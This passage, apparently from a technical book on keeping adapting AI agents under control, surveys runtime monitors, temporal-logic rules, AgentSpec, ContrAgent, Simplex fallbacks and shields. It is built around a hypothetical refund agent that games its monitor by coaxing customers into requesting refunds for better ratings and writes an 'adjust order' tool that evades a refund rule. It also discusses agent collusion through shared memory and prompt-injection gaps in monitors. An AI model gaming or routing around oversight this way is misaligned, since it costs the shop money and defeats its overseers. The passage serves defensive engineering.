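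An agent that joins in collusion because it has become advantageous is responding to new information, and its goals may not have changed. The more serious worry is that shared memory could favor some goals over others. An agent that cares about influencing its successors has a reason to write notes that make them share its aims, while an agent that cares only about its current task does not. Over many rounds of shared memory, the goal of influencing successors could become more common even if it starts out rare. The collusion game does not test this, because its agents could copy one another's choices but could not decide what later agents would remember.

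## Turning requirements into runtime monitors

Many of the failures in these experiments consisted of a single visible action, such as a refund outside the policy, an unauthorised deletion, or a password sent to a stranger. A runtime monitor is a program that reads a running system's events and reports whether a stated requirement holds. It could have caught these actions as they happened, whatever change in memory or weights had caused them. The difficulty is stating the requirement precisely enough for a program to check. Software engineers were working on this problem long before language models existed.

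### Requirements that software can check while it runs

In the 1990s, Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather argued that a system can stop meeting its requirements without any change to its code, because requirements rest on assumptions about an environment that changes. They proposed adding code that gathers evidence, while the system runs, of whether and how far it still meets its requirements.

Some requirements can't hold all the time, so a monitor that treats every lapse as a failure isn't much use. Requirements documents traditionally list what a system SHALL do, without exceptions. *RELAX* (Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues, 2010) introduced a language for loosening some of these statements. The people responsible for the system first decide which statements must always hold. These are invariants and stay as written. If the environment makes any of the others hard to guarantee, engineers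 add a phrase such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE or AS MANY AS POSSIBLE. In the paper's example, a requirement that an office synchronise a worker's devices every 30 minutes becomes a requirement to do so at intervals as close as possible to 30 minutes.

Fuzzy logic, which lets a statement be true to a degree between 0 and 1, gives these phrases an exact meaning. Whittle and colleagues illustrate it with the number "roughly two". A value of 2 fits perfectly, values below 1.5 or above 2.5 don't fit at all, and the degree of fit changes in a straight line between them:

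$$m(x) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|x-2|}{0.5}\right).$$

A value of 2.25 therefore fits to degree 0.5. The 0.5 describes how well the known value fits and is not a probability.

In the refund agent, the 200-dollar limit should be an invariant, while "reply within an hour" could become "reply as early as possible". RELAX permits any adaptation within the declared flexibility, including ones the designers never thought of. If the shop loosened its refund policy to "follow the policy in as many cases as possible", the agent could break the policy in some cases to reply faster or get better ratings.

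RELAX also requires engineers to record which property of the environment matters, what the system can measure, and how the measurements reveal the property. For example, an aircraft with only direction-finding equipment has to work out its position from its distances to known points. For the refund agent, the property is whether customers receive what they are owed, but the system can only measure star ratings. Engineers who had to write down how the ratings reveal that property would probably notice that the connection is weak.

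Another approach is to set requirements for how often other requirements succeed. *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems* (Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues, 2011) calls these awareness requirements. In its ambulance dispatch example, ambulances should arrive within 10 minutes 60% of the time and within 15 minutes 80% of the time, measured daily. The success rate for avoiding unnecessary extra ambulances should not fall two months in a row. An awareness requirement can also refer to another one. For example, a database search should succeed 95% of the time each week, and that weekly target should be met 75% of the time over a month.

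Monitoring rates and trends suits an adapting agent because drift may show up over many cases before any single case looks alarming. The shop could require that at least 98% of refunds be correct in a sample that staff audit each week. However, a weekly audit would catch a collapse as sudden as the one in Shao and colleagues' customer-service simulation only after more bad refunds.

The rule in one of the ambulance examples would be dangerous in an adapting agent. If ambulances miss their arrival targets, the system sends a message to all its users and then lowers the targets to 50% and 70%, so that it sends another message only if performance gets worse. This prevents repeated warnings, but it also lowers the standard whenever performance falls below it. An agent that drifted slowly could meet its latest target every week while moving further from the original one.

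### From a rule to an automaton

To stop a particular bad action, a monitor needs a rule about the order of events. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". $\mathsf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ always holds, $\mathsf{F}\,p$ means that $p$ holds eventually, and $p\ \mathsf{U}\ q$ means that $q$ eventually happens and $p$ holds until then.

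Software can translate such a formula into an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states. The automaton reads one event at a time and moves between states according to a table. Its current state records everything about past events that is relevant to the rule, so the automaton doesn't have to reread the history at every step.

The record of a running system is always unfinished, so a monitor needs a third verdict besides "satisfied" and "violated". *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, defines a rule as satisfied if no possible continuation of the record could violate it, violated if no possible continuation could satisfy it, and undecided otherwise.

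Take the rule "no refund without a prior request". As a formula, it is

$$(\neg\,\textit{refund}\ \mathsf{U}\ \textit{request})\ \lor\ \mathsf{G}\,\neg\,\textit{refund}.$$

Either no refund happens until a request arrives, or no refund ever happens. The automaton has three states.

| State | Verdict | If a request arrives | If the agent proposes a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Undecided | Move to Requested | Move to Broken |
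| Requested | Satisfied | Stay | Stay |
| Broken | Violated | Stay | Stay |

All other events leave the state unchanged. When a customer describes a broken kettle, the automaton stays in Waiting. When she asks for her money back, it moves to Requested, and the agent can pay her. If the agent proposes a refund before she asks, the automaton moves to Broken. The monitor reads the proposal before the payment service acts on it, so it can reject the refund in time. Rules like this one, where every violation happens at a definite moment, are called safety properties.

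The formula still permits any number of refunds after one request, so the shop would have to run a separate automaton for each order and count the payments. Someone also has to decide what counts as a request. If the agent records customers' requests, it can create the event that permits a refund. A form that the customer submits would be a more reliable source.

The rule "every complaint is eventually resolved" causes a different problem:

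$$\mathsf{G}(\textit{complaint} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\textit{resolved}).$$

No finite record can show whether the shop's agent follows the rule that it must eventually resolve every complaint. A complaint that has been open for 90 days doesn't violate the rule, because the agent might still resolve it tomorrow. Even if the agent has resolved every complaint so far, the next one might stay open forever, so the monitor can't report that the rule is satisfied. It would return "undecided" for as long as the shop operated.

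Adding a deadline of seven days makes violations detectable:

$$\mathsf{G}(\textit{complaint} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}_{\le 7\text{ days}}\,\textit{resolved}).$$

The monitor times each complaint and reports a violation if seven days pass without a resolution. It still can't establish that the rule is permanently satisfied, because a later complaint may miss the deadline. It also can't enforce the rule by blocking, because there is no action to block when an agent does nothing. It can only remind the agent, alert the staff or hand the complaint to another component. The deadline changes the rule's meaning too, since a resolution on day eight would satisfy the original wording.

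No formula over these events can express the rule "serve the customer's interest." Suppose two customers report broken kettles, ask for refunds and receive 40 dollars each. One wanted the money, but the other would have preferred a replacement and didn't know the shop had one in stock. The agent served only the first customer well, even though the two event records are identical. An automaton always returns the same verdict for the same record, so it must be wrong about one of the customers.

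The shop could add an event that shows whether the agent offered a replacement. That would distinguish these two customers, but other pairs would still look the same. Souza and colleagues call goals without clear criteria for success "softgoals" and replace them with measurable constraints before monitoring them. For example, "fast assistance" becomes arrival within 10 or 15 minutes. An ambulance that arrives in nine minutes with the wrong equipment meets this constraint but may not help the patient.

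### An agent that obeys the rule and defeats its purpose

Suppose the refund agent learns that customers who receive refunds usually give five stars. It tries to issue refunds without waiting for a request, and the monitor rejects them. Then it asks one customer, "Would you like to request a refund?" The customer says yes, the refund goes through, and the customer leaves an excellent rating. The agent saves the lesson "offer customers the chance to request a refund early in the conversation".

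From then on, a typical record shows a complaint, a question from the agent, a request and a refund. The automaton moves from Waiting to Requested and correctly reports that the rule is satisfied, since every refund follows a request. But the shop wrote the rule so that refunds would go to people who had decided for themselves that they wanted their money back. A customer whose kettle only needed descaling, and who would have happily learned how to do it, now takes the money instead. If refund requests rose from 80 to 240 a month, at 40 dollars each, the monthly cost would rise from 3,200 to 9,600 dollars, with each payment still far below the 200-dollar limit.

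A customer's request is much weaker evidence of what the customer wants once the agent has learned to produce such requests, but the monitor records the same event either way. Composer's needless clarifying questions would also have looked ordinary in a record.

Forbidding the agent from mentioning refunds before the customer does would stop it from telling customers about rights they don't know they have. The customer whose return label arrived a week late is entitled to an exception, and an honest agent should tell her. Even under this rule, the agent might learn to hint at refunds without using the word.

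An awareness requirement would work better here. The shop could track the share of refund requests that come after the agent brings up refunds, and call for a review if this share rises two months in a row. The monitor would not have to judge any single conversation. A rise could mean either that the agent had drifted or that it had started informing more customers of their rights, so a person would have to read some of the conversations.

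### Monitors for language-model agents

Current tools apply these methods when a language model calls other software. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules with three parts: a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In its example, a proposed bank transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is someone outside the family and, if so, requires the user's confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or make the model re-evaluate its plan.

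In one test, an agent received instructions to run 25 kinds of risky code, and the researchers wrote one rule for each kind. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In 58 of the remaining cases, the agent had written code without the bug it was told to include. Excluding those, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 to run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six would have interrupted someone unnecessarily.

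AgentSpec also stopped a household robot agent from completing any of the hazardous tasks, such as pouring water on a laptop, in ten categories. The agent's completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules took less than three milliseconds on average, while the agents' tasks took about 10 to 25 seconds. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the results show that the rules work when somebody has foreseen the danger but provide little evidence about other dangers.

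ContrAgent, from September 2026, uses temporal logic to check whole sequences of tool calls. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write each rule as a contract that pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If something goes wrong, the monitor can report whether the service or the agent was at fault. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, which makes the open-source software that ContrAgent was developed from.

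They tested it on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures in seven areas, including banking, healthcare and hotels. Only some of the tasks were permitted under the procedures. The table shows averages for an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took about two seconds per task without supervision.

| Supervision | Success on permitted tasks | Safety on forbidden tasks | Extra time per task |
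|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

Putting the procedure in the prompt and using a second model both prevented most violations, but they also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Prompting did worse as procedures grew longer, and with ten or more constraints the agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks. ContrAgent avoided most of this loss of legitimate work.

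Its safety score also stayed at 98% when Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, while the prompt's score fell from 94% to 45%. As with the payment limit, the verdict doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, but an agent that has changed may produce events that the rules don't cover.

In a replay of recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, ContrAgent wrongly blocked fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models and 4.5% for the worst model. But it missed about a quarter of the unsafe runs. Correcting its reading of the most important event raised the share of unsafe runs it caught only from 75.1% to 75.4%, so Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in the rules.

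ContrAgent caught only 54.7% of the unsafe recorded runs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test. This is hard to reconcile with the live safety score of 98%. Without supervision, the agent was safe on 32% of forbidden tasks, and catching 54.7% of the rest would have raised the score to only about 69%. So the 98% score is a poor guide to how many violations the same rules would catch elsewhere.

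A monitor of tool calls can also miss harm that involves no tool call. In tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, ContrAgent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, and others took effect through the text of its reply. The refund agent could likewise give a customer false information about the returns policy without calling a tool.

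Counting violations can also exaggerate a problem. In another set of customer-service tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the area. When Xiao and colleagues also required it to follow every rule each time, its score fell to zero. The main reason was that it often broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which would matter much less to a shop than an undeserved refund. Without that rule, its scores rose to 59% in retail, 26% in airline and 19% in telecom tasks.

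ContrAgent gives definite verdicts on what has happened so far. Other monitors estimate the probability of a future violation, and the Agent Behavioral Contracts framework allows a rule to hold with a stated probability.

### Who writes the rules

A shop's managers know its refund policy but probably can't write temporal logic, and its engineers may misunderstand the policy. Language models can help translate the policy into logic, but their mistakes are sometimes hard to spot. Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that people can't trust rules drafted by a model without checking them, because a small error in a rule can undermine the monitor's guarantee.

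Wang and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model. The AgentSpec rules it wrote caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of eight traffic violations by a self-driving car, whereas the handwritten rules had prevented all eight. Some of o1's rules were too narrow, protecting the sensitive files it had seen as examples but not similar ones. Others were too broad, such as one that banned the household robot from pouring anything, even water on a plant.

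The paper's results for the household robot are less clear. It reports that the generated rules caught 95.56% of risky cases, but elsewhere calls the same number precision, which is the share of flagged cases that were actually risky. It gives recall, the share of risky cases caught, as 70.96%, so the rules may have missed about 29% of risky cases. Newer models would probably write better rules, but someone would still need to check that the rules match what the shop meant.

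ContrAgent gives the model fewer chances to make mistakes. The model fills in templates, and ordinary software connects them to a fixed list of tests, such as whether the agent called a certain tool or whether an amount exceeds a limit. The software then translates each formula back into plain language for a person to review, and checks whether the rules contradict one another. These steps can catch mistranslations and conflicts, but they don't detect missing rules.

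People with authority over the policy should approve the rules. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a business owner approves what the agent should do, while an engineering lead helps specify the evidence it needs and maintains the tests. Each rule has a permanent identifier, so tests and records of the agent's behaviour can refer to it even after the software changes. Song also forbids any component that improves the agent from changing the criteria used to judge it. The refund agent could suggest a better way to explain the policy, but it couldn't remove the 30-day limit, even if too many refunds were failing the check.

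Song also insists that missing evidence is different from a negative answer. If the refund agent can't reach the delivery database, it can't determine whether the parcel was late. A badly written check might treat the failed lookup as "no delay" and block a valid refund, or treat it as "no problem found" and allow an invalid one. Song's method requires the agent to hold off or pass the case to a person. This is sensible engineering advice, but Song supports it with worked examples, not a controlled experiment.

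### When the agent gains a new tool

A rule that blocks calls to a tool named "refund" does not block refunds made through a tool with another name. Suppose the refund agent writes a new tool called "adjust order", which changes the price of a past order and returns the difference to the customer. If the agent reduces the price of a 40-dollar kettle to zero, the customer gets 40 dollars back. The monitor records a call to "adjust order" but no refund, so the automaton stays in Waiting and reports no violation.

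ContrAgent's rules can carry over to different models only if those models share the same set of tools, and an agent that writes its own tools breaks this condition. Wang and colleagues likewise say that new kinds of risk need additional AgentSpec rules. Researchers working on self-adaptive systems had already identified the underlying limit. In a longer version of the awareness-requirements paper, Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues cite Berry and colleagues' argument that a system can adapt only as far as its analysts can anticipate which changes to detect and how to respond. That limit still applies to the monitor's rules, even though a language model can now go beyond what its analysts anticipated.

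The simplest protection is to block every tool that the rules don't mention. One AgentSpec rule takes this approach to pouring, allowing the robot to pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list, such as houseplants. In the refund agent, a new tool would stay blocked until somebody had reviewed it and updated the rules. However, this would remove much of the benefit of letting the agent write its own tools, especially if it writes several a day.

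Song suggests a less restrictive arrangement in which new tools start without any privileges. The agent may write a tool called "adjust order", but the tool can't reach the payment service until a system outside the model grants it access. A tool that only formats dates could run without such access.

The shop can also put the monitor in the payment service. If every payment has to go through that service, the monitor can check for a customer's request whichever tool the agent used. It would catch "adjust order" even if it had no record of that tool. It would still miss a new tool that sent customers free replacement kettles, because those ship from the warehouse without a payment.

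## Switching to a trusted fallback

Rejecting a command is enough to stop a refund, because the money stays where it is. A car travelling towards a wall keeps moving even if its next command is rejected, so something else has to take over the brakes early enough to stop it.

Control engineers built the Simplex architecture for this situation. An untrusted controller normally runs the system. It performs well, but nobody has been able to verify it. Engineers have verified that a second, simpler controller keeps the system safe, and this one serves as the fallback. A decision module passes on the untrusted controller's commands as long as the fallback could still keep the system safe afterward, and otherwise hands control to the fallback. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents the design as a way to introduce new control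 software while a system is running, and applies it to a semiconductor manufacturing process. An adapting agent poses a similar problem, except that it produces the upgrades itself.

The Boeing 777 works on the same principle, according to *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008). Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller could handle.

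### The recoverable region

A system can be within every safety limit and still be certain to violate one. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every safety limit now, from recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. The decision module has to keep the system in recoverable states.

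For a car that brakes in a straight line, the region is easy to calculate. At speed $v$ and with braking $b$, the stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ m}$$

for a car at 20 m/s with 5 m/s² of braking. If the system needs half a second to notice the danger and apply the brakes, the car travels another 10 m first. The switch must therefore come by 50 m from the wall.

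This assumes that the car holds its speed during the half second, but an untrusted controller might accelerate. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, include this in their model of a train that must stop before a given point. If the delay is $T$ and the greatest possible acceleration is $A$, the distance needed is

$$vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2b}.$$

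With $A = 2$ m/s², the car needs about 54 m.

Engineers rarely have such a neat formula. For a complicated machine, they usually calculate a smaller region that they can prove is safe, so the decision module switches earlier than it needs to. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this early switching by doing the heavy calculations in advance and assembling a region that fits the current conditions while the robot drives. They tested the method on a real robot whose untrusted controller had learned by imitation. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

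### Shields and adaptive shields

Handing over all control is a drastic response to one bad command. A shield changes or rejects single actions before they take effect, and leaves the learned controller in charge of everything else. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, credits the idea to Alshiekh and colleagues in 2018. If the controller chooses from a list, the shield can remove the unsafe options. If it chooses a number, such as an acceleration, the shield can substitute the nearest safe one. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, write this as

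$$\tilde{\pi}(x) = \arg\min_{u \,\in\, \mathcal{U}^s(x)} \|\pi(x) - u\|,$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the action that the controller proposes in state $x$, and $\mathcal{U}^s(x)$ is the set of safe actions there. Suppose the car is 52 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and its controller asks for an acceleration of 2 m/s². By the train formula, the most it can safely have for the next half second is about 0.93 m/s², so the shield allows that much. The drawback, as Jäger and colleagues point out, is that a filter of this kind can switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe region, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the machinery.

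A shield also depends on assumptions about the world, and cautious assumptions reduce performance. If engineers can guarantee only 4 m/s² of braking, the car must start braking 60 m from the wall, even if its brakes are stronger. An adaptive shield permits more as evidence comes in. In another version of the train example, Feng and colleagues suppose that a commanded acceleration $u$ produces an actual acceleration $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. The shield starts with cautious bounds on both and tightens them with each noisy measurement. Once the measurements support 5 m/s² of braking, the car can wait until it is 50 m from the wall to brake. The proof of safety then holds with a stated probability, because noise can make the estimate wrong.

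Feng and colleagues require that new knowledge never cause a state the shield classified as safe to be reclassified as unsafe. This is reasonable when the unknown quantities are constants, as they are in this example. But if the brakes wear out, the earlier measurements no longer give a valid bound, and a shield that only tightens its estimates would keep using them.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that a shield can safely learn from each completed run and use what it learned in the next. Updating the shield at every step, however, may let unsafe behaviour through, even if each version is safe by itself. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent may have to take actions its shield blocks to collect the data that would improve the shield.

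### Adaptive flight control

Aviation faced the problem of certifying software that learns in use long before language-model agents existed. To certify a conventional flight controller, engineers design it for a mathematical model of the aircraft, show that the controller stays stable even if the model is somewhat wrong, and check that the software implements the design exactly. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings in flight, usually by some form of machine learning. It might compensate for a damaged wing, or replace the long lists of settings that engineers prepare for different speeds, heights and weights. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* says that an aircraft often has as many as 30 such lists, each of which needs certifying.

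NASA worked on these controllers for decades. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study by NASA and Honeywell for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), mentions an adaptive wing on the F-111 military jet and tests on an unmanned scale model of a commercial aircraft. No commercial aircraft then used the kind of adaptive controller they studied. Wilkinson and colleagues trace the difficulty to a basic idea behind safety rules, that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates.

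Rushby gives more specific reasons. The controller and the mechanism that adjusts it work on the same task and can interfere with each other. Engineers can't verify stability against a model in advance if the system learns that model in flight. Under the rules, software should also be a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm, which a learning controller isn't. Rushby thought advanced control theory could deal with the first two problems but not the third. There was also a bad precedent in the X-15 rocket plane crash, which killed the pilot and which Rushby attributes to adaptive control.

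Simplex could avoid these problems, because only the fallback and the switch would need certification. Rushby found it attractive as a way to improve fuel efficiency and cut down the lists of settings. The certified controllers could be crude, since they would only have to be safe.

Rushby was much less hopeful that Simplex would help with damaged aircraft, the emergencies that advocates of adaptive control talked about most. A fallback certified for an intact aircraft may be useless after part of a wing has come off, so something would have to disable the protection and let the adaptive controller try to fly the aircraft. He thought nobody could certify an automatic switch for this, and pilots would never use a manual one.

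### Why the guarantee is strong, and what it needs

The argument for Simplex doesn't mention how the untrusted controller works. Let $R$ be the recoverable region and $x_k$ the state at step $k$. The decision module passes on a command only if every outcome that the model allows lies in $R$. Otherwise it uses the fallback's command, which keeps the system in $R$ by definition. In both cases,

$$x_k \in R \;\Rightarrow\; x_{k+1} \in R,$$

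so a system that starts in $R$ never leaves it. The controller's weights, memory and training appear nowhere in the proof. Unlike a limit on the size of each update, this guarantee doesn't weaken as updates accumulate. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the untrusted controller changes.

The untrusted controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, without having to determine why the pilot had stopped flying.

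The guarantee covers only what engineers include in the definition of $R$. If $R$ covers only collision avoidance, a car that circles a car park forever satisfies it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget. This is closer to checking that a system still pursues its goal, but it works because the goal is a list of places.

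The proof also depends on a sound model of the environment. Suppose the car's brakes have worn from 5 to 4 m/s² and nobody has updated the decision module. It switches at 50 m, the car covers 10 m before the brakes act, and it reaches the wall at

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 4 \times 40} \approx 8.9 \text{ m/s}.$$

Stolz and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of a vehicle steering around obstacles. A shield with outdated assumptions allowed collisions when the vehicle was heavier or its brakes weaker than before, and updating the shield eliminated those collisions. Their method automatically passes changes in the engineers' models on to the shield, but somebody has to record those changes first.

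The model used for the safety check must cover the machine's surroundings as well as its physics. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, contrast a drone confined to a block of airspace with a self-driving car. An ordinary navigation system can determine whether the drone is inside its block. To judge whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, the safety check has to detect the pedestrian, which usually requires machine learning, so the check may be no more reliable than the system it guards.

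The system also needs a safe fallback. A car can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it circle in a safe place. Even for cars, stopping isn't always safe. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of reports from San Francisco of robotaxis interfering with emergency responders. The switch itself can also be dangerous. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that if a controller's learned setting goes out of range and the system jumps back to a fixed value, the sudden change could be unsafe. They add that controllers that adjust their control settings directly may have no backup.

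Finally, the fallback needs enough time to act. In *Runtime-Assurance for AI*, a talk about machine learning that keeps changing in use, de Niz (2020) shows how a drone can crash even when its safety component computes the right command, because faulty or hostile software can delay the command past its deadline. De Niz's design protects both the safety component's memory and its place in the processor's schedule.

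### Payments, messages and half-finished work

The refund agent has no equivalent of braking once it has sent a payment or a message. The shop can ask for the money back, but the customer may refuse, and if the agent revealed a private address, the shop can't make the customer forget it. The decision module therefore has to check payments and messages before the agent sends them.

Sha's simpler example, sorting, is a better guide here than a vehicle. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one has been verified. A small trusted program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. It then checks that the result is in order, and if the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is correct whichever new program replaces the fast one, and Sha notes that even a person could take its place.

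Checking a refund is much harder than checking a sorted list. A program can confirm the amount, the delivery date and the existence of a request, but it can't establish that the customer was honest about the broken kettle. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) reports a similar limit in a system that reviews agents' proposed changes to cloud infrastructure before they run. The system enforces the approval procedure, but it gives only probabilistic assurance that an approved change is the right one. *ADMITBench* (2026), which tests the advice of language models in industrial plants, also separates the model that proposes an action from the program that judges it, and states that this separation doesn't provide the formal guarantees of a verified safety system.

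Finding a fallback is difficult too. *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering and operations, puts a rules engine between learned agents and validated programs, such as solvers. That suits tasks a conventional program can do. But no verified program can hold a conversation about a late return label, so the shop's fallback would probably be a member of staff or a standard form. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting these methods to language-model agents an open question, because the failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored procedures instead of broken hardware. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance all the ways such an agent might fail, so a single layer of enforcement won't be enough.

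Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself do harm. Suppose the refund agent is exchanging a kettle, and the decision module halts it after it cancels the original order but before it places the new one. The customer is left with neither a kettle nor a refund. To keep the system in a recoverable state, the decision module would have to check before the cancellation that a simple program could finish or undo the exchange. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes useful techniques for this, including simulating an action before carrying it out, rules for halting safely, and tokens that identify each action so that it can't run twice. When it's unclear whether a refund went out, the fallback can send it again with the same token without paying the customer twice.

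The shop could also create recovery time by holding every payment for an hour. This would let staff cancel a sudden run of bad refunds, but honest customers would have to wait.

### When the shield hides the problem

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, accept that shielding can guarantee safety even after unrestricted learning. But they argue that it doesn't show that the learned policy is safe, and may hide that the policy has forgotten its safe behaviour. They instead restrict the weight updates.

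Experiments support part of this objection. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents to play a two-player snake game, some with a shield against collisions and some without. When all of them later played without a shield, the agent that had trained without one did best. Penalising the shielded agents by 100 points for every blocked action didn't close the gap. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns against switching a shield off suddenly, because the agent relies on it too heavily, and proposes phasing it out instead. Both papers tested small learned controllers in games and simulations, and their results are more direct evidence that shielded agents fail to learn safe behaviour than that they lose behaviour they had already learned.

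This may not matter much if the shield is perfect and permanent, but checks on language-model agents are far from perfect. Suppose the refund agent's check misses a quarter of bad proposals, roughly ContrAgent's rate on recorded runs. If the agent proposes 20 undeserved refunds a month, about five get through. If it drifts until it proposes 400 a month, about 100 get through, even though the check still misses only a quarter of them.

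The shop should therefore count how often the check intervenes. Stolz and colleagues use this rate as one of their measures of whether a learned controller still suits its system. A rising rate would suggest that the agent is relying on the check, but a steady rate wouldn't rule out a problem, because the agent could be learning to make bad proposals that the check accepts. The researchers in the snake experiments tested for this more directly by having the current agent play 1,000 games with the shield off every 10,000 training steps. The shop could also test its agent without the check, using simulated customers and a payment service that moves no money.

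## Recomputing guarantees while the system runs

A count of blocked refunds shows what the agent has already tried. The shop also wants to know how likely the next conversation is to end in an undeserved refund, and whether that probability is still acceptable after the agent has changed. Engineers of self-adaptive systems have a method for this called runtime quantitative verification. They keep a probabilistic model of the running system and update its numbers from recorded events. After each update, a program checks whether the system still meets its requirements.

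### From event counts to a probability

The model is often a Markov chain, which is a set of states and the probability of moving from each state to each of the others. These probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there.

Suppose the shop's engineers model a refund conversation with a start, two intermediate states and two endings. The agent either checks the delivery date or skips the check, and the conversation then ends with or without a bad refund, meaning one the policy doesn't allow. In 1,000 recorded conversations, the agent checked the date 900 times and skipped the check 100 times. Bad refunds followed 9 of the 900 checks and 11 of the 100 skipped checks, so the estimated probability of a bad refund is 1% after a check and 11% without one.

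The shop requires the probability of a bad refund to stay below 5%. In probabilistic temporal logic, which adds probabilities to the operators introduced earlier, this is

$$P_{<0.05}\,[\,\mathsf{F}\ \textit{bad refund}\,].$$

A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in a bad refund:

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.11 = 0.02.$$

The agent passes. Now suppose it adopts the workflow change that it considered after the broken kettle, which moved the refund step ahead of the date check, and it starts skipping the check in 90% of conversations. The sum becomes

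$$0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9 \times 0.11 = 0.10,$$

and the requirement fails. The managing system could then restore the old order of steps, or send every unchecked refund to the staff, and run the calculation again.

A sum with two terms doesn't require special software. Model checkers become useful when a chain has thousands of states or contains loops, such as one that lets the agent ask for more photographs of the kettle any number of times.

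### ENTRUST and the underwater vehicle

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) builds this kind of checking into a method called ENTRUST. Its main example is a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors that all measure the same property of the sea, such as its salinity. The controller can switch each sensor on or off and change the vehicle's speed. The vehicle has to take at least 20 accurate measurements in every 10 metres and use no more than 120 joules on the sensors over that distance. If several configurations satisfy both requirements, the controller picks the one with the lowest weighted sum of energy use and slowness. If it can't find a suitable configuration within two seconds, the vehicle must stop.

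In one scenario, the vehicle travels at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 switched on, each taking four measurements a second. It takes about 29 measurements in the 3.6 seconds or so it needs to cover 10 metres. When sensor 3 deteriorates to one measurement a second, the total falls to about 18. That would be too few even if every measurement were accurate, and Calinescu and colleagues calculate that only 13 would be accurate.

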